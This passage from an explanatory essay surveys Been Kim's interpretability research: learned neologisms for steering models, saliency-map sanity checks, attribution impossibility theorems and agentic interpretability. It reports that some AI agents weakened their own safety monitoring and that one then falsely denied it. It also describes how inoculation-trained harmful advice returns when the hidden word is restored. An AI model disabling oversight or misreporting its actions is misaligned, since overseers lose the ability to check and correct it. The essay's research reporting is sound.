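Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. To control the length of its answers, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in prompts that asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. With "ensure", none of Gemma's answers to the test questions fell within the requested range; with the new word, many more did. The score measures only length, and the longer of the paper's two sample tiramisu recipes lists ladyfingers as an ingredient but never uses them.

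The second word was meant to make Gemma's answers more varied. In the test, Gemma had to guess the correct whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within 10 tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 tries would give it only about a 20% chance. The word spread out the guesses and greatly improved the odds. Hewitt and colleagues had trained it on varied answers to general questions, so it also worked on a new kind of task, though a very simple one.

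The third experiment tried to convey a concept from the machine to humans. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a word, good*ₘ*, on the answers Gemma rated highest and lowest. Requests for "extremely good*ₘ*" answers then produced an average rating of 3.8, against 3.2 for "extremely not good*ₘ*". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good*ₘ*, Gemma refused and mentioned hazardous ingredients. Its lowest-rated answers were often refusals, so the experiment revealed a little about the model's standards. But the comparison does not include the ordinary word "good", so it cannot show that the new word captured anything different.

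### Asking a model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on the larger Gemma-3-4B. They trained one new word on single-sentence answers, then prompted the model for ten synonyms. Its answer was that the word is Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its synonyms included "no", "lack" and "absence".

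This looked like a failure until the researchers asked for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8, so the drop did not come from adding just any word. A blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, adds that "lack" reproduced the terse tone of the training answers better than an explicit request for a single sentence.

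Hewitt and colleagues call a model's own account of a new word self-verbalization. They test the account with plug-in evaluation, which means replacing the new word in the prompt with the account and measuring whether the answers change in the same way. A machine-only synonym is a word, such as "lack", that has the intended effect on the model but seems unrelated to a human reader. The effect of "lack" is real even though the story about Ancient Greek was invented, so plug-in evaluation can find a useful word in a false explanation.

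The main study covered seven concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each and 100 test questions. For longer descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the replies into one instruction. The scores show how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each method closed:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
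|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can score high without being accurate. The training answers for the last concept were factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, which is a different behaviour, yet Gemma's replies to it scored higher for wrongness than the training answers did.

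Gemma's synonyms for the word that made it say "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The researchers had started that word's embedding from "single", so Gemma was probably describing the starting point rather than what training had added. According to the blog post, nobody yet knows under what conditions self-verbalization works.

### New words against descriptions

These results favour the view that existing words suffice, at least for simple concepts. Most of the difference between 92% and 83% comes from "like"; without it, the long descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. The researchers had also produced all the training answers by giving a stronger model plain English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible", so each concept had a short description before it had a new word.

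Examples in the prompt can also define a new word without training. On five of the concepts, ten examples closed 46% of the gap for Gemma and 96% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. This supports using new words but weakens the case for training their embeddings, at least in stronger models.

A harder test used three concepts at once: short answers, answers with more numbers, and "likely" answers, meaning answers that are more probable than a reference answer according to a Gemini model. People have no everyday word for the last concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together and compared them with putting five examples in the prompt. The word for "likely" worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the examples. When they asked for all three qualities, the combined score (a harmonic mean of the three success rates) was 0.48 for the new words and 0.39 for the examples. The new words did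 much better on "likely" but worse on numbers, where they succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 87% for the examples.

It is uncertain how much of the meaning of "likely" the new word captured, because short answers tend to be likely. The new word for "short", used alone, produced likely answers 72% of the time, more often than the word for "likely" did. When the researchers asked for likely answers with more numbers, only 4% were short, so the word for "likely" does not simply mean "short", but only 24% were likely. The researchers also compared the word with examples, not with a description, so the most promising case for new words does not settle the dispute over existing ones.

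*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) offers better evidence that a word can help a model more than its definition does. The researchers gave several open models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that returns 1 when two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt made the models much more accurate than adding a description of the rule did. For the rarer XNOR, which returns 1 when the bits match, neither the name nor the description helped. The researchers think that models learn to use such a word by seeing it often. Because "XOR" is an existing word, the result supports using names rather than descriptions, but it doesn't show that new names work better than old ones.

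The concepts in Hewitt's two papers came from people, except for good*ₘ* and "likely". Neither paper tests whether a person learned a machine concept from a new word, as the grandmaster study tried to do with chess positions.

### Steering with new words

Later groups have mostly used new words to control models. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), Park, Ramamurthi and Terry trained two words on Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to young schoolchildren. They compared each word with a plain English instruction and with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of trainable weights. Each word required training 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for LoRA.

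On 300 test questions, the "short" word closed 95.5% of the gap and the English instruction 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 85.7%, the invented word 69.2% and LoRA 60.3%. The "short" LoRA model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Park and colleagues did not look for the best LoRA settings and call that comparison limited. The comparison with plain English is stronger evidence, and it again supports using existing words.

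Combining the two words worked poorly, though the position paper counts combination among a new word's main advantages. The score for brevity fell to 84.5% and the score for child-friendliness to 23.4%. Part of the problem may be that Park and colleagues trained on a single phrasing, "Give me a … answer". When Hewitt and colleagues trained longer and on 16 phrasings, the average score for prompts with two new words rose from 52% to 76%. Berthon and colleagues combined words that they had trained separately, using training examples that each mixed the target skill with others the model already had.

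### Confining unwanted traits

Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that teaches a useful habit and a harmful one together. One response is inoculation prompting, in which developers put an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before the harmful examples during training, so that the model associates the harmful behaviour with the instruction. They then leave the instruction out when people use the model, but any user can type it and bring the behaviour back. A new word might prevent this, because developers can stop users from entering it.

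O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, introduced a new token for a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in that mode. Unlike Hewitt's method, this training changed all the model's weights. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, marked as quarantined, and tested it without the token. Its rate of harmful answers was 31.5 percentage points lower on similar questions, and 20.25 points lower on broader tests, than that of a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

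Plain-English inoculation did better on the similar questions and about as well on the broader ones. The separation was also incomplete, since harmful answers to the similar questions rose from 21% to 51% when O'Brien and colleagues told the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode". The method failed on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, stayed closer to Hewitt's method. They trained a new word on a frozen model from about a thousand pairs of answers, with and without the harmful trait. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, using only the new word to mark the harmful ones, and deleted the word before testing. The harmful examples also contained a harmless habit worth keeping, the mention of historical background. The table gives the results for extreme-sports advice,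 compared with an established English version of the technique:

| Model | Misaligned answers to typed English prompts: English label | The same: new word | Habit kept: English label | The same: new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.1% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.5% | 5.6% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 12.2% | 1.0% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

The new-word version used more safe examples, but these do not explain its advantage, because the English label still produced 27.9% misaligned answers on Qwen with the same examples. The method failed on two other traits, harassment and agreement with users' wrong answers. It also hides a trait without removing it. When Africa and Holmes restored the deleted word, the dangerous advice returned. Even without the word, attackers with access to the weights could bring back much of the advice on Gemma and some on OLMo.

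Their tests also suggest that a word may steer a model's answers but fail as a name for the concept, which matters if such words are meant to help people understand models. In a pilot, they trained words only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had. In 11 of 12 settings, the model could not reliably recognise the concept in new answers or say which of two answers showed more of it. Training on direct questions about the word solved this in 17 of 18 runs.

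The models described even the better-trained words poorly. Africa and Holmes asked each model 90 times what the word for reckless sports advice meant. Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and occasionally gave answers such as "risky" and "careless". Gemma tended to answer "understand" and "lied". OLMo answered "entity" and "object", which fit "thing", the word whose embedding was the starting point. The word still confined the dangerous advice in all three models.

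## What Kim thinks interpretability can and cannot do

A new word can steer a model without helping people understand it much. Kim had already seen similar limits in popular interpretability tools. Between 2018 and 2023, she co-wrote three studies of such tools. Each study undermined an assumption about what the tool reveals, and the results changed what she asks of the field.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

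People in the TCAV study could barely tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and compared the maps along the way. Separately, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Neither network can recognise a bird, so a map that explains its decisions should differ from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

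Plain gradients, which measure how much the score changes with each pixel, passed both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which works from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its map of a bird hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird's outline remained, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer no longer resembled the original. Someone looking at the map could easily miss that. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model.

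Later work has kept the tests but disputed some of the results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents evidence that the outcome depends on the pictures. When a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses weight randomisation to check a new design.

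Kim's summaries have sometimes been too broad. In *Been Kim*, an essay from around the start of 2023, she wrote that explanations of trained and untrained models are indistinguishable, without adding that some methods had produced different explanations for the two.

### What an attribution score leaves open

A saliency map is one kind of feature attribution, which gives every input a number for its contribution to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the widely used SHAP. Completeness means that the scores Φ add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a set of baseline inputs, μ:

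$$\sum_{j} \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Linearity means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income. It outputs 0.2 for the baseline income of zero and 0.7 for an applicant who earns 50,000. Under completeness, income's score must be the difference, 0.5. The applicant wants to know whether earning more would help, but the score would be 0.5 whether the model's output was rising, flat or falling at 50,000. If the output were the same at zero and at 50,000, the score would be zero, even if a small raise changed the decision.

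Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. From the scores alone, the user must decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls". Specificity is the worst-case chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

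which a coin toss already achieves. The theorem covers models flexible enough to bend as needed, including ordinary neural networks, but not linear models. It also requires a baseline that reaches beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

This worst-case result does not show that SHAP misleads on a typical model, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight datasets. In a December 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim reported that on one standard set of images the methods did about as well as guessing. With simpler models, some methods worked on some datasets, but users could not know in advance which ones. This matters in practice because one group of researchers had taken near-zero SHAP values to mean that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the results.

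For someone with a precise question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simple alternative of changing the feature and rerunning the model many times. In a 2023 Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim allowed that a noisy attribution tool might still help people, if a controlled trial on the actual task showed that it did.

Two later works reach similarly negative results from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Both add reasons to distrust a single feature's score, though neither retests the 2022 theorem.

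### Finding a fact and changing it

In the third study, Kim and her colleagues set out to find where a language model stores ethical knowledge so that they could edit it. They planned to use ROME, a method for rewriting facts in a model's weights, but checked the method first. Kim recalled in her Stanford lecture that the checks turned into a different paper.

ROME's designers chose where to edit with a technique called Causal Tracing. When the model GPT-J reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the activations of a few adjacent layers from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the probability returns:

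$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5, which suggests those layers carry much of the fact. On average, the early layers had the largest effects, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried to overwrite them at different layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, yet the edits worked. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

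These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for a fact's location to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer. Anyone choosing a layer for such edits can still ignore the tracing, but the result does not show that tracing locates facts incorrectly.

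Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and amplifying facts, among other variants. Tracing predicted success best when the edit imitated the tracing set-up by making the model give the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result. They report the same pattern for other models, datasets and editing methods, their main evidence that it is not peculiar to ROME. Kim's advice in her lecture was not to treat a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored, and perhaps not to justify an editing method by the location it edits.

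### From safe use to learning

In 2019 Kim told Quanta Magazine that people should understand a model "just enough to safely use the tool", which they could do by confirming that it reflected useful human knowledge. She said the experts in her medical projects already had lists of concepts and wanted to test those rather than get new ones from a machine. She rejected "trust" as the goal because people are easily fooled into trusting something.

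By 2022 she wanted more basic research as well. The abstract of *Beyond interpretability*, her keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, calls for studying models "as scientific objects, in isolation and with humans" and proposes a shared language that will be imperfect but useful. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes an experiment from the talk in which people played a cook in a busy kitchen and got advice from a machine. Faulty advice did less damage when it came with a purpose, such as chopping tomatoes for the pasta sauce, than when it was only an instruction. When people received the advice only during training, faulty advice with a purpose helped as much as perfect advice with a purpose. Explanations can therefore be useful without being fully accurate, at least in a simple game.

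Kim's essay argues that interpretability researchers had mostly built tools by intuition, while drug developers have biology to guide their trial and error. Researchers in Tübingen, for instance, found that image classifiers respond more to texture than to shape, so a map that highlights an elephant's outline may suggest that the network recognises the shape when it is responding to the skin.

In her December 2023 talk at a workshop on alignment (making AI act in line with human values), Kim blamed the failures of attribution on researchers forcing everything that machines represent into terms people already had. In her words, "we pretended M is H". She compared the problem to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that grows slowly between people, to someone who must first learn about Korean culture. She argued that people and machines have even less in common, so learning new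 concepts "might be the only way" for people to communicate with machines about values. She cited the grandmaster study as evidence that people can learn such concepts.

A listener pointed out that important dangers might remain in M minus H however much people learned. Kim agreed that the gap would never close and that some of it might be beyond human intelligence. She suggested choosing carefully what to learn, perhaps starting with a known problem such as hallucination. That is sensible for known problems, but people cannot choose to study a danger they have not noticed. The abstract of her November 2024 lecture in Chicago, UChicago CS's *Alignment and interpretability* (2024), repeats the argument that people should expand what they know but does not answer this objection.

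In October 2025, Conor Griffin interviewed Kim and Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, for *Explaining AI explainability*. Nanda was mainly concerned with keeping control of powerful future systems, while Kim emphasised the differences between human and machine thinking. She warned against assuming that the ideas in a model's written reasoning are organised as a person would organise them. Both wanted to help users understand the systems they rely on.

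In 2019, Kim used human concepts as her standard for judging a model, but by 2023 she saw them as a starting point that people had to go beyond. She still thinks, as she told Quanta Magazine, that conversation between people and machines is the crux of interpretability. She has never asked for a complete account of a model.

### Models as teachers

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should help people understand them through conversation. Agentic interpretability has three components:

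- The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that nobody asked for.
- The conversation runs over many turns, so the user can ask follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings.
- Each side builds a mental model of the other. The language model keeps track of what the user knows, and the user gets better at predicting the language model.

Kim and her co-authors contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as probes and circuit analysis, in which researchers examine a passive model. In the grandmaster study, the players saw only AlphaZero's moves and calculations. A system that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and design puzzles to match. This and the paper's other examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

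One objection is that a fluent explanation can be false. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can mislead, and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. David Bau, one of ROME's creators, told Persuasion that such reasoning is worth reading but is just another output of the network, not the full story. Kim and colleagues largely agree: "Models do not know why they behave as they do." They hope a person and a model can work out the reasons together, as a friend's questions can help someone understand their own habits.

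They would test the result by prediction. After discussing with a model what it considers a good answer, a person should be able to guess how the model will rate answers that neither has seen. This would catch many false explanations but not all, since even Gemma's invented story about Ancient Greek led researchers to a word that worked. Accurate predictions show that an explanation is useful, but not that it describes what happens inside the model.

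In the paper's "open-model surgery", researchers would talk to a model while cutting connections or amplifying activations, and ask it to explain what changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. But the researchers can catch a lie this way only if they interpret the internals correctly, and Hase and colleagues showed that an intervention can easily succeed without confirming the theory behind it.

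Conversation also makes a method hard to evaluate. The user's replies shape what the model says next, so each user gets a different explanation and experiments are hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues call this problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Other language models could stand in for users in early tests, but testing whether people have learned requires human participants. Critics might also object that a conversation leaves nothing for others to inspect. For this, Kim and colleagues propose a written summary, like meeting notes.

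Kim and her co-authors concede that their approach may miss important behaviour in models that deceive, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. *Agentic Interpretability*, their June 2025 post announcing the paper, presents the approach's main safety benefit as a defence against gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand over decisions to AI systems they do not understand. A reader objected in the comments that bad incentives cause disempowerment and better understanding would not change them. The reply was only that understanding helps by keeping people involved in what AI does. A co-author who called the idea "Been's brainchild" worried that a model with a better picture of its user might also become better at deceiving people.

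The paper describes 2025 as a window of opportunity, while models are largely cooperative and their knowledge is not yet mostly superhuman. The assumption that models are cooperative looks less secure now. In October 2026, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. Two cases are too few to show that most models are uncooperative, but the false denial shows why a model's own account needs checking.

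### Other approaches in 2026

DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved closer to one part of Kim's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on safety, and said it would measure progress on test tasks. The team also advises researchers to try prompts, probes and other simple methods before inventing new ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites work at Anthropic on a model's awareness of being tested, in which simply steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

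This supports Kim's complaint in her 2023 talk that "we made a lot of hammers, but we couldn't find a lot of nails". But human understanding is also a goal in itself in agentic interpretability, and testing whether a method fixes a problem may not measure that understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach on these grounds, arguing that whatever work beats simple baselines will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. Kim's prediction test could help because it would measure a person's understanding directly.

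The interpretability company Goodfire defended a more ambitious view in October and November 2026, arguing that neurons are legible. If people can understand a network's neurons in familiar terms, fewer of its concepts should require new words. That would weaken Kim's case for a new vocabulary, but it would not show that people already have every concept the network uses.

According to Jack Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team turned from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had struggled to reach a complete account of a model's mechanisms but had more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production. This success supports Kim's view that language is a good medium for understanding models, but also suggests that existing words can be useful.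 The monitors serve developers who want to catch bad behaviour, whereas Kim wants users to learn. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the system writing the text can hallucinate thoughts the monitored model never had, so the problem of unfaithful explanations remains.

Kim's worry that people will fall behind is now a practical problem in theoretical computer science. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of a leading conference says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. The video can show that the author understands the result, but the author may still know nothing about how the model found it.
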